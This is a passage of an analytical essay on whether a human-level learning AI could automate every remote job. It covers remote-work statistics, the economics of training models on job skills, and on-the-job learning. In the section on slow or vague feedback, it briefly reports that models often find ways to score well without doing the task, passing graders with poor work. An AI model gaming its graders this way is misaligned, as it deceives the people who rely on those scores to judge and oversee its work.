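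A job that requires a licence can still count as remote. Tax advisers, lawyers and radiologists may need a licence, but it restricts who may do the work, not whether they can do it through a computer. A licensed radiologist who reads scans at home has a remote job. Whether the law would let a machine do the same work is a separate question, which arises once a machine is able to do it.

Signatures are easy to send electronically, so needing to sign documents doesn't stop a job from being remote. If an engineer's signature on a drawing makes the engineer legally responsible when the building cracks, that responsibility is an obstacle to automating the job, but the job can still be remote. A notary who must by law be in the room to watch a client sign, however, has a physical task, even if it is brief.

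Jobs that depend on relationships built in person are the hardest to classify, because people disagree about what is lost over a video call. *Occupation teleworkability indices* (2020), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, uses two separate indices. One estimates whether an occupation can technically be done remotely, based on how much its workers physically handle tools, machinery or people. The other covers social interaction, which may make remote work harder without preventing it.

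That seems right for most jobs, but it counts some jobs as remote that aren't. A fundraiser has a remote job if donors would give about as much after a video call as after lunch. But if the large gifts come only from people who have met the fundraiser several times, then meeting them is an essential task, and the job isn't remote. A job is remote if the employer or client would still accept the work without the meeting, and one could often find this out for a given job.

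### How many people work remotely

Official statistics mostly record where people worked, which depends on employers' preferences as well as on the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for labour data, found that 22.4% of people at work in 2025 did at least some of their paid hours from home, and 10.5% did all of them. The shares differ enormously between occupations:

| Occupation group, US, 2025 | Some or all hours at home | All hours at home |
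|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 65.4% | 36.1% |
| Business and financial operations | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Legal | 52.7% | 19.5% |
| Office and administrative support | 25.1% | 14.0% |
| Education, training and library | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 13.1% | 5.0% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The education row shows how far Dingel and Neiman's 98% is from ordinary practice. In the computer row, ordinary practice understates how many jobs could be remote. More than a third of these workers did no paid work at home, although most of them presumably could have. Many people use a computer in an office all day because their employer wants them there.

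The overall level has barely changed since. *Remote jobs are booming again* (Scripps News, autumn 2026) gave the bureau's latest figures as 10.7% working entirely from home and another 11.2% for part of their hours. The Census Bureau counts people who work mostly from home, and by that measure the share was 12.9% in 2025, according to Boston 25 News' *Where Americans are still working from home*, up from 5.7% in 2019. In Canada, official data reported in HRD's *How many workers are still working from home?* show that 17.4% of employed people usually worked most of their hours from home in May 2025.

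Surveys of what people *could* do give higher numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 36.9% of wage and salary workers could work at home in 2024–25, which is almost identical to Dingel and Neiman's figure, though probably by coincidence. In the 2017–18 survey, 28.8% could work at home and 24.8% did, although only about one worker in twenty worked mostly from home then. About a fifth of those who did work at home were never paid for it. The survey evidently counted many people who only did small tasks at home, such as answering email in the evening.

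Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA) reported a still higher share in *Arbeitszeiten in Deutschland*, which found that 52% of employees could work from home in 2025, up from 42% in 2019. In a March 2026 survey of American working parents, reported in Pew Research Center's *Does working from home make work-family balance easier?* (2026), 35% said their job could "for the most part" be done from home, but only 17% were working from home all or most of the time. Pew's wording would also cover the auditor who has two weeks of stock counts to do on site.

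About a tenth of American workers do all their hours at home, but that share isn't quite a safe minimum for remote jobs, because it includes anyone who works at home for pay, with or without a computer. In agriculture, 10.1% of workers did all their hours at home in 2025, close to the national rate, and some of them were presumably farmers who live on their farms. The 7.2% in personal care and service occupations probably include childminders.

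### The definition used from here on

From here on, a job counts as remote if a worker could do all its essential tasks through a computer and an internet connection, to the standard that employers and clients accept in ordinary times. Where the worker currently does the job doesn't matter, so an accountant who commutes to an office can have a remote job, while a childminder who works at home does not. Licences and legal responsibility don't affect the classification, but an essential physical task rules a job out. By this definition, the tax accountant's job is remote, the estate agent's isn't, and the radiologist's depends on whether it includes biopsies.

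No published figure measures exactly what share of jobs count as remote work. In the United States, the share is probably well below 37%, because that estimate includes nearly all teachers. It is probably above the roughly 10% of workers who now work entirely from home, because many others do computer work in offices. Even the low end of this range is more than 15 million jobs.

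## The argument from human-level learning to every remote job

The argument that a human-level learner could do every remote job has five premises:

1. Some people learn each remote job, from instruction and experience.
2. In a remote job, all of that instruction and experience can reach the worker through a computer.
3. A human-level learner that gets the same instruction and experience reaches the same skill.
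4. Somebody gives it that instruction and experience.
5. Running it costs no more than the wage.

Therefore, every remote job is automatable.

The first premise is close to a truism, since somebody does every existing job and nobody is born knowing how. O*NET OnLine's *Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP)* gives nine levels for how long a typical worker takes to reach average performance, from a short demonstration to more than ten years. The exceptions are jobs that depend on being a particular person. A retired footballer who records video greetings for fans has a remote job, but a machine with the same charm and knowledge of football couldn't supply a greeting from that footballer. Few jobs are like this. Even where reputation matters, as in consulting, newcomers can build one by doing good work.

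### Experience from outside the computer

Whether a job is remote depends on its tasks, not on how the worker learned them. A nurse on a telephone advice line works entirely through a headset and a screen, but probably learned on a hospital ward how fast an infection can get worse. O*NET OnLine includes essential experience in other jobs as part of a job's training, and some of those other jobs are not remote. The nurse also had twenty years of ordinary life before any training, which included being ill, being embarrassed and looking after other people. Taken literally, the second premise is false for some remote jobs.

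The best reply comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he accepted that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but argued that an individual can learn the language without having such a body. "Interactional expertise" is the fluency someone gains by talking with specialists without doing their work. Collins himself, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, spent so long among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves that he could essentially pass as one of them.

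*Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) describes a way to test this with imitation games like Turing's. People who had learned a specialist group's language without doing its practical work used that language indistinguishably from people who had done the work.

This helps the argument considerably, because much remote work consists of talk, text and decisions that a worker can put into words. The nurse on the advice line, for example, never touches a patient. But the experiments tested how people talked, not whether their advice was good. Collins also had a body and a childhood, and he learned from physicists who treated him as a fellow human being. His example suggests that a learner can skip the physical side of one profession, but not that it can skip physical and social life altogether.

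A machine would have to get all of this second-hand, from writing, recordings and conversation. That may matter much more for a bereavement counsellor than for a bookkeeper. The premise is easier to defend if it requires only that the worker can get the instruction and experience, or an adequate substitute, through a computer. For the advice line, a substitute might be thousands of recorded calls, with a record of what happened to each caller afterwards.

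### Being taught and being trusted

Trainees depend on people who are willing to teach them. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a blog post from around the start of 2025, gives the example of a support specialist at a business software company, who has to learn the common problems, keep up with new features and bugs, and judge when to ask for help, whom to ask and what to ask for. All of this requires colleagues to answer questions, and an employee who suspects that the newcomer is a replacement has a good reason to answer badly or not at all.

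Customers may also treat an AI differently from a human trainee. According to the post, an AI running a business might be easy to cheat, especially if people found out it was an AI. An AI could therefore do the same job as a human trainee but learn different things from it.

However, employers have more reason to train a machine than a person. Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company become productive enough to justify their cost after about six months. An employer pays for those months with every new hire and loses the benefit when the person leaves. The employer can keep a trained machine and copy it, which could easily justify paying experienced staff to teach it.

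The fourth premise is also stronger than it needs to be. A job is automatable if a machine *could* do it, so the argument only requires that somebody could provide the training. A firm that refuses to train a machine may keep its human bookkeepers, but its refusal doesn't show that a machine couldn't do the bookkeeping.

No employer can order clients to be candid, though. Some clients might tell a human counsellor about an affair but keep it from a machine, and others might find the machine easier to tell. When clients withhold things they would have told a person, the machine has less to learn from, and human-level learning ability doesn't make up for missing experience.

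### Cost and accountability

The definition of AGI doesn't limit computing costs, so the fifth premise could fail even after a machine reaches the learning threshold. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, offer one way to check this premise. They collected 240 projects that human professionals had completed, most of them through freelance platforms. They define "autoflation" as the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if each went to the cheapest option, human or AI, that does it acceptably. The measure excludes unacceptable AI work by treating its cost as infinite.

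Freelancers can be hard to undercut. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, so a machine would often have to do more than a day's work for less than $200, including the cost of failed attempts. A machine that replaced a lawyer charging several hundred dollars an hour could cost far more to run and still be cheaper than the lawyer.

Computing has tended to get cheaper, so a human-level learner that is too expensive at first might not stay that way for long. The cost of teaching it the general knowledge a job requires, such as tax law, can also be spread across all its copies. But each copy still has to learn its own employer's clients and systems, and every hour it runs costs money. The premise will therefore probably become true for different jobs at different times, starting with the best paid.

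Even if all five premises are true, some jobs require more than skill. If the law required a licensed person to take responsibility for every tax opinion, a machine as skilled as the best tax adviser couldn't meet that requirement, because the client would have nobody to sue and the regulator would have nobody to ban from the profession. Sutskever told Patel that there would be strong pressure to deploy fast learners throughout the economy unless regulation stopped it, which he thought might happen.

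Perhaps one adviser could sign opinions that a hundred machines had written. If the signature is a formality, this removes nearly all the human work. But if the adviser has to check each opinion properly, a person still has a job doing the checking. Legislators could also change the rule, for instance by making the company that operates the machine liable. Until they do, the conclusion covers only remote jobs that the law doesn't reserve for people.

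### Which people the machine has to match

The most serious gap in the argument is that "any skill a human can" is ambiguous. On the weak reading, a machine need only learn as well as the median adult, who might never manage to learn interpreting or actuarial work. The argument is valid only if the machine can learn each job as well as the people who succeed in learning it.

No one person could learn every remote job, because they would lack both the time and the aptitude. Learning just four occupations at the top of O*NET OnLine's scale would take up a forty-year career. Copying a machine solves the problem of time, since each copy can learn a different job, but every copy has the same aptitude, so if the original could never learn to work as an interpreter, none of its copies could either.

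Goldfeder and colleagues point out that people often confuse two senses in which humans are general. The average educated person can do a wide range of things, while humanity as a whole can produce a specialist in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Tests of AI differ in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard. Mazeika and colleagues contrast this with their own benchmark, which is meant to represent the remote economy and so combines the skills of many specialists.

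Shane Legg uses separate names for the two standards. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He defines both by what a system can do, not by what it can learn, but a similar gap could separate a machine that learns like most people from one that learns like the best learners.

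#### How far a median learner would get

How many remote jobs a median learner could do depends on what keeps median adults out of the demanding ones. More training would get them in if they lack preparation, but not if they lack aptitude.

Some evidence suggests that aptitude limits which jobs people can do. *(Not just) Intelligence stratifies the occupational hierarchy* (Wolfram, 2023) estimated average cognitive ability in 360 British occupations. On an IQ scale with a population average of 100, the estimates ranged from 87 for packers and bottlers to 114 for physical scientists. Scores also varied somewhat less within the higher-scoring occupations, as we would expect if demanding jobs require a minimum ability that many people don't have.

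But only about a quarter of the variation in ability was between occupations, so people with the same job differed a great deal. Some people could also have learned jobs they don't hold. Many capable people, for example, never try to become physicists because they lack the money, the school grades or the interest.

Studies of training are more directly relevant. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, describe influential work by John Hunter, who found an average correlation of 0.54 between tests of general mental ability and success in job training. Their own analysis of 630 samples gave slightly lower figures. A correlation of 0.54 means the tests account for about 29% of the variation in trainees' success, which is a lot for one short battery of tests but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Hunter also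 found that ability predicted performance better in complex jobs, where a median learner would be most likely to struggle.

Studies of students suggest that preparation matters more than learning speed. Koedinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that students using educational software start with very different amounts of knowledge but improve at surprisingly similar rates. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found robust support for this in a large and diverse sample. If the finding is right, students who are behind mainly need more practice. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes the same pattern in general chemistry. The middle half of students ranged from 54% to 69% in initial knowledge, but their learning curves were nearly parallel.

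These results are less certain than they seem. Refitting the same statistical model to different portions of the same practice records can more than double the estimated variation in learning rates. The students had also already enrolled in the courses, and they were practising exercises designed for them, which don't exist for most of what a litigator or a research mathematician has to learn.

The disagreement matters more for machines than for people. If median learners need only more practice, a machine of median ability could keep practising long after a person would have stopped, and might eventually learn almost any job. If median learners reach a ceiling, extra practice won't get the machine past it. Both could be true of different jobs, since people might learn introductory chemistry at similar rates but still reach ceilings in research mathematics.

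My best guess is that a median learner could do the jobs that most remote workers hold, because bookkeeping, claims handling and customer support employ far more people than interpreting or mathematics.

 That would still fall short of *every* remote job.

#### What it takes to reach every job

From here on, a human-level learner means a system that can learn each job as well as a typical person who learns it successfully. This is close to ARC Prize's standard. A machine that matched the best learner in each field could learn all of them, but a slightly lower standard is enough for the argument because clients also hire interpreters who aren't the best in the world.

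General tests of cognition may not show whether a system meets this definition of AGI. A system at the 99th percentile on some ability is still behind 1% of adults, more than two million people in the United States, and the most demanding jobs probably draw heavily on that group. A stricter test would require a system to match the top score in the human sample on every ability, but Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. For any particular job, training the system alongside human trainees and comparing the results would be more informative.

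### New remote jobs

When machines have taken over work in the past, people have moved to other work. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of human calculators, who did arithmetic for a living until electronic calculators replaced them. They could retrain for other jobs, which the electronic calculator couldn't do because it had no general cognitive skills.

A human-level learner could follow displaced workers into newly created remote jobs. Neither people nor machines have done a new job before, and the five premises apply to it just as they do to an old one. These jobs would therefore not protect displaced workers from automation for long.

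Suppose a new kind of remote job takes six months to learn, for both the first person and the first machine. The employer can then copy the machine, and each copy needs to learn only what is specific to its clients, while every additional person needs the full six months. People would have the job to themselves for six months at most. If the machines instead depended on trained-in skills, people might have the job to themselves for much longer, until a developer had collected enough examples or built suitable practice tasks.

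The strongest reason to doubt this corollary is comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can be profitable to hire someone who is worse at everything. Suppose an hour of machine time produces $500 of value in chip design or $60 in customer support, while an hour of a person's time produces $30 in customer support. If there are too few machines to do all the chip design that firms want, they will bid the price of machine time up towards $500 an hour. Nobody will pay that for $60 of customer support, so people keep those jobs.

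This protection lasts only while computing is scarce. If the price of machine time fell to $20 an hour, the machine would be worth using in customer support too. A person who produces half as much per hour could then compete only by accepting less than $10. New remote jobs might still exist for people, but they would pay poorly.

The corollary also doesn't apply to physical work, or to work that customers want a person to do. If machines learned only as well as the median adult, new jobs that require unusual aptitude would remain open to people who have it, but most displaced workers would lack it.

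### Whether automating all remote work requires a human-level learner

Even if human-level learning is enough to automate every remote job, a system that can do every remote job doesn't have to be a human-level learner. MIRI's "Kludge AI", the bundle of specialised programs, might do every job that exists today and learn nothing new afterwards.

Mazeika and colleagues think this unlikely. They write that an AI that automates all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the same general cognitive skills as humans, and could therefore automate new jobs as they arise. A system overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it performs worse on anything different. Requiring no overfitting therefore already assumes a quite general system, one that can handle unfamiliar cases in every remote occupation. But an AI could have "many" human cognitive skills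 and still need far more practice than a person does.

A better reason to believe the converse is that learning is part of most jobs. A support specialist has to learn about new bugs as they appear, and an accountant with one difficult client can't practise on a thousand similar ones. The people consulted for *If AGI Means Everything People Do...* broadly agreed that many practical tasks require continuous learning from little experience. A system that did every remote job for several years, without developers retraining it for each change, would have to be good at learning this way.

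A system that could do every remote job still might not be a human-level learner. It could learn quickly about new clients and new software but be very bad at learning an unfamiliar game or a physical skill. It could do the remote work of AI researchers, though, including those trying to build better learners. If people could eventually build a human-level learner, the system probably could too.

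A perfect score on the *Remote Labor Index* itself would be much weaker evidence. The index covers 23 of the freelance platform Upwork's 64 categories of work, and it excludes work that involves dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team. Each project also comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, which makes the test fair and repeatable but removes most of the local knowledge an employee would have to pick up on the job.

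If a machine gets the same instruction and experience as the people who successfully learn a remote job, and still can't do the job as well as they can, it isn't a human-level learner. One such failure is enough to show this, however many other jobs the machine can do.

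## Which remote jobs could be automated before the threshold

A machine below the learning threshold might still be able to do many remote jobs. Developers can make up for slow learning by working out what a job requires, producing many practice examples, and training the model on them before release. They only have to do this once, because every copy of the model then has the skill. Whether this is profitable depends on how many examples the model needs, what each one costs, and how much paid work the skill replaces.

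### Training a skill once and selling it to everyone

Much of this training takes place in simulated workplaces. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI. For office work, a supplier might build a working copy of Excel and write hundreds of tasks for it, such as turning raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. Each task has a grader, usually a program or another model, that scores every attempt during reinforcement learning.

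A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, but one interviewee estimated about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. Mechanize, a company that sells such material, estimates that the computing needed to train on a task adds about $2,400. The company benefits if its prices look small by comparison.

Models also need far more practice than people. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Patel granted that this training can still be very profitable, because developers spread its cost over billions of sessions.

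Training a skill in is worthwhile when:

examples needed × cost per example < wages saved across all positions that share the skill

The wages saved are net of the cost of running the machine, and they stop accumulating when the skill goes out of date.

Two cases show how much it matters whether many employers need the same work done. In the first, a hypothetical clerk processes suppliers' invoices, a job that is much the same at thousands of firms. The second comes from a dinner conversation that Patel (2025) described in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist said that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. But the model would have to learn what macrophages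 look like on slides prepared in that laboratory's way, and somebody would then have to build another training process for the laboratory's next small task.

| Invented figures | Invoice clerk | Macrophage task in one laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost per example | $4,000 | $10 |
| **Cost of training** | **$400 million** | **$30,000** |
| Positions sharing the skill | 200,000 | 1 |
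| Wages saved per position per year | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Years before the skill goes out of date | 3 | 1 |
| **Total wages saved** | **$24 billion** | **$10,000** |

Training a model in the clerk's skill costs more than 13,000 times as much as training it in the other task, but returns 60 times what it costs. On the other task, the laboratory would get back only a third of what it spent. The AI researcher was right that a model could learn that task, but nobody would have a good reason to pay for the training.

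Training the model would pay if four laboratories prepared their slides identically, because together they would save $40,000. It would also pay for a single laboratory if the model needed fewer examples. If a new technician can learn the task from 50 dots, a model that learned as efficiently would cost $500 to train.

Employers already train people for positions that only one person holds. Once a machine needs no more examples than a person and is cheap to run, training it for a single position should usually pay too. Below that threshold, training a machine in a skill pays only if multiple positions use the skill, and each improvement in sample efficiency reduces the number of positions needed.

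However, the developer doesn't receive everything that employers save. Patel cites an estimate from Epoch AI that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and thinks this is partly because rivals can train on a finished model's output. A developer whose rivals can copy a skill within months has little time to recover the cost. This hardly matters with a 60-fold return, but it could discourage developers from automating a job that only just meets the condition.

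### What makes an occupation wait

The most obvious obstacle to automating a job is that too few people do it to justify the cost of training. If training costs $400 million and automating each position saves $100,000 a year, 4,000 positions would cover the cost in one year. Most occupations in a large economy are bigger than that, so this obstacle is more likely to rule out a specialism, such as drafting one unusual kind of insurance contract.

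Local knowledge is a more serious obstacle, because it divides a large occupation into many small ones. The 200,000 invoice clerks share the rules of double-entry bookkeeping, but only one of them knows that a certain supplier sends every invoice twice. A developer can train a model in bookkeeping and sell it to all their employers, but training it on that supplier's habits would help only one of them.

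Slow or vague feedback makes each example more expensive, or useless. The model needs some successes to learn from, and Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one in every 64 or 128 attempts. The grader also has to recognise success. Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, and preventing this takes many rounds of revision. Even in software, where automatic tests run in seconds, work can pass without being good. Reed (2026) noted in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing real programs.

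Some tasks, such as placing an online order, are hard to train models on even though the result is easy to check. In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asked why models had improved so much more slowly at using websites and ordinary applications than at programming. He answered that a skill must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can practise it many times in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same faulty program, but can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers therefore have to build imitation shops and email services, which at the time took a lot of labour.

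Patel expected better programming models to solve this by building the imitations themselves. Work such as winning a court case or an election is harder to imitate. Each case or election takes months, depends on how real people react, and happens only once, so a developer can't rerun it repeatedly to find out which decision determined the outcome.

Reed also argues that the internet contains an enormous amount of finished code, but mainly descriptions and advice for most other work. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. For most of these other jobs, better sample efficiency won't help until someone has a record of people or machines doing the work. Companies could collect such records by first selling AI as an assistant, if their customers agreed to share the data.

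Finally, when the work keeps changing, there is less time to recover the cost of training a model in a skill. How much this matters depends on how people find out about the changes. A model can read a new tax rate in its context because the rate is published, but it can't learn that way that a client has lost confidence in its finance director, because nobody publishes that.

By contrast, an occupation that requires long preparation could still be automated before the threshold. O*NET's preparation times include both professional training and learning on the job. Lawyers may each spend ten years studying law, but much of what they learn is the same, so a developer can train a model on it once. Six months spent learning how one family business operates may be a bigger obstacle, because that knowledge is specific to the business.

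### Five occupations

The table applies these features to five occupations that people can often do remotely. The entries are judgements based on typical duties, not measurements.

| Occupation | Local knowledge | People sharing the skill | Feedback | Changes in the work | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transcriptionist | Little | Fairly few | Immediate | Slow | Early |
| Customer service representative | Moderate, mostly in writing | Very many | Quick | Frequent but announced | Early at large employers |
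| Tax accountant | Moderate | Many | Slow | Yearly and published | Simple returns early, advice later |
| Software developer | A lot | Many | Quick for tests, slow for design | Frequent | Many tasks early, whole job later |
| Management consultant | A lot | Many | Slow and vague | With every client | Late |

A medical transcriptionist turns doctors' dictation into written records. Hospitals have large stores of recordings with corrected transcripts, so a model would have plenty to practice on, and a grader could compare its transcripts with the corrected ones word by word. Transcriptionists get used to a particular doctor's accent and abbreviations, but a model might be able to do the same with a few corrected pages in its context.

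Whether customer service could be automated before the threshold depends more on the employer. A telephone company with 10,000 representatives can pay to train a model on its own products and past calls, and it already writes down its policies for human staff. A software firm with three support staff can't justify that cost, and much of what its staff know about last week's bugs may never have been written down.

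The tax accountant's job is difficult to automate mostly because some of the feedback comes late. A developer can check the arithmetic in a return immediately, but bad advice may go unnoticed until the tax authority examines it years later. The accountant's long training is less of an obstacle, since the law is public and the same for everyone.

Software development offers the most favourable conditions for practice but also requires a lot of local knowledge. A new developer can spend months learning why a company's code looks the way it does. Patel thinks programming presents unfamiliar problems every day, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028. But demand could rise even if machines did most of today's programming tasks.

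Management consulting comes last, although it requires less specialised preparation than accountancy, because its results are hard to judge. Example reports are easy to write, and data suppliers already hire consultants to write them. But it may take years to find out whether a reorganisation helped a client, and even then people will disagree about why.

### Whether this can automate a whole job

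If this is right, some jobs could be automated well before the learning threshold. Patel argued in essays from 2025 that none could. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) described spending more than 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for the podcast. Patel rated their work five out of ten, but thought the bigger problem was that they didn't improve, whereas human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

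Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has also never played. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. In December 2025, Patel concluded that it was "not possible to automate even a single job" with a predefined set of skills, because workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and context, and these vary by person and by day.

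That claim is too strong. In earlier decades, machines with one fixed skill replaced the entire occupation of human calculator. Patel's own June 2026 essay gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of jobs predictable enough to automate long before modern AI, although both occupations still exist. It is more plausible that most remote jobs have some essential part that depends on knowledge no developer can supply in advance. Under the definition used here, one such part is enough to keep a job from being automatable.

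Patel also estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. This was a guess, and it concerns jobs lost rather than jobs that could be automated. Patel's timelines have since become much shorter. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

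Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, took the opposite view. They told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* that the methods of 2025 could automate white-collar work within five years even if nobody invented better ones, provided developers had enough of the right data for each job. Bricken thought this would hold even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", and Douglas said the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries.

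Comparing costs with wages supports the case for automating the shared part of each job. US workers earn a combined $18 trillion or so a year, according to a Mechanize announcement quoted in *You Better Mechanize*. Spending $1 billion on each of O*NET's nearly 1,000 occupations would cost about $1 trillion, less than 6% of one year's wages. Counting only remote jobs would reduce both figures, but the gap leaves plenty of room for error. Patel and Douglas have both invested in Mechanize, so Patel's doubts about its method are at least not self-serving.

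The same approach fails for local knowledge. If each of 15 million remote jobs also needed 100 practice tasks of its own, at $4,000 each, the cost would be $400,000 per job, or several years' pay for most workers, and $6 trillion in total. Many of the tasks would be out of date within a year or two.

Douglas suggested ways to make training examples easier to get. One was to judge longer tasks by their results, such as whether a website stays up and people like it. Another was to train models on recordings of "every screen in America", which would give them much more relevant experience to start with. Employers and workers would have to consent to the recordings. They would include a lot of local knowledge, but would start going out of date as soon as recording stopped.

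Developers could also specialise a model in stages. A legal technology company might train a general model on legal work, then on one country's law, and a large law firm might train that version further on its own files. Each stage needs only the examples that the earlier ones lacked, and the cost condition applies to each stage separately. An insurer with 2,000 people handling similar claims could afford its own stage. Patel's podcast is close to the worst case for this approach because it has only a few editors, who serve one person's taste. This suggests that before the learning threshold, the same remote job will become automatable sooner at a large employer than at a small one.

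### Reinforcement learning on the job

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with much of Patel's June 2025 essay, including that mass automation of white-collar work would require further progress. But he rejected Patel's contrast between reinforcement learning and the way people learn. He argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and then adjusting what they do, and that a model could do the same, with reinforcement learning making the adjustments.

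Greenblatt thought that current models were worse at this because they were less reliable at judging their own work, especially once they were training to satisfy that judgement, and because they learned less from each experience. Both are differences of degree that developers can reduce gradually. Greenblatt expected AI to reach very high performance despite learning little from each experience, partly because developers can train a model once and use it many times.

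If models and humans differ only in degree in how well they learn, it is less likely that all remote jobs will stay out of reach until a single breakthrough. As models need fewer examples, training them should become profitable for an industry, then for a large employer, and eventually for a single position. But a difference of degree can still be large enough to prevent a job from being automated. One worker may handle a few hundred difficult cases a year, and a model that needs 100,000 will not learn the job from that worker's cases, however closely its method resembles human learning.

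Patel's June 2026 essay describes Cursor Tab, a feature that suggests edits to programmers and keeps learning after release. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal of predicting which edits users will accept. No model Patel knew of learned different things for different users in this way, because one person's sessions don't contain enough data.

User feedback is also hard to interpret. Douglas sometimes closes a suggestion from Claude that is 90% right and copies out the useful part by hand. A system that treated the closed window as a failure would wrongly learn that the whole suggestion was bad.

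### Long contexts and good notes

A model may not need to change its weights to learn on the job. Models learn much more efficiently from material in their context than in training. Patel noticed this in 2025, when a model that had been making bad suggestions for an essay began making good ones after being shown a rewritten paragraph. Patel's June 2026 essay presents the optimistic case, then replies to it. The case is that if employees need six months to become productive, a model with a large enough context could hold all six months of experience in it.

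Six months of a worker's experience is too much for GPT-6 Astra to take in at once. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or roughly two million words, which is around two and a half times the model's limit. A recording of everything on the worker's screen would be around 1,000 times too long, because an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

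Patel also objected that models tend to get worse as their contexts fill up, and that long contexts take a huge amount of memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, needs about 320 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes. Newer designs compress this, and Patel didn't think architecture was the main obstacle. A more basic objection was that people who get better at a job keep a few lessons from it and forget most of the rest, rather than remembering every day exactly.

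Notes that keep only the lessons can leave out too much. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the automatic summary of their session left out the reason for it. A comment in the code explaining the reason would probably have prevented this. But it is harder to write down why one joke in a transcript works and another doesn't.

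The saxophone comparison exaggerates the problem for most remote jobs. Patel's students are all beginners, but a model already has considerable skill from training. It is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who could learn a lot from a page of notes about the songs and the singer's habits. Notes should therefore be enough for jobs that combine a common skill with local facts people can state. They are least likely to be enough when the skill is specific to one employer and nobody can explain it, as may be true of the biologist's dots.

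Patel's essay describes two possible ways to get such learning into the weights. One is *on-policy self-distillation*, which uses the model at the end of a long session as a teacher. The original model attempts the same work, and training moves its predictions closer to the teacher's. This gives the model feedback on every token and doesn't require a grader for the whole task.

The other, which Patel calls "dreaming" and considers much more speculative, has the model build its own simulation of the job and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, does something similar. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person who had also had two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Unlike a simulation supplied by a developer, one that the model builds itself adds no outside information. If dreaming worked for office jobs,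 it would therefore be a real improvement in sample efficiency, not a substitute for one, but an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

### Whether training on many skills teaches learning

The cost condition assumes that each skill must be paid for separately, which may be its weakest assumption. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a commentary from August 2026, attributes to Patel the view that AI learns a skill only from many checkable examples of that skill. The commentary rejects this view even for current models, and also rejects the practice of asking which skills will have data and adding them up. If practice at one job makes the next easier to learn, later jobs will need fewer examples.

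Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has taken a similar position. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he told Patel that models generalise well beyond the tasks developers can check, and that developers could automate software engineering even if models didn't generalise this way. But one supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics practice, which is easy to produce, doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

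Patel's evidence against broad transfer was that the developers were paying to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things on the job. Patel accepted that training models to use very common tools makes sense, but thought the rest of the spending showed that developers expected on-the-job learning to remain poor. This is weak evidence, because a developer who expected a human-level learner in three years would still want something to sell until then, and training for a widely shared job could pay for itself within weeks.

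In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, a reader of Patel's December 2025 essay suggested that varied practice might itself teach a model how to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more imitation workplaces pick up new tasks faster after release, with no further training.

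## Evidence on learning an unfamiliar task

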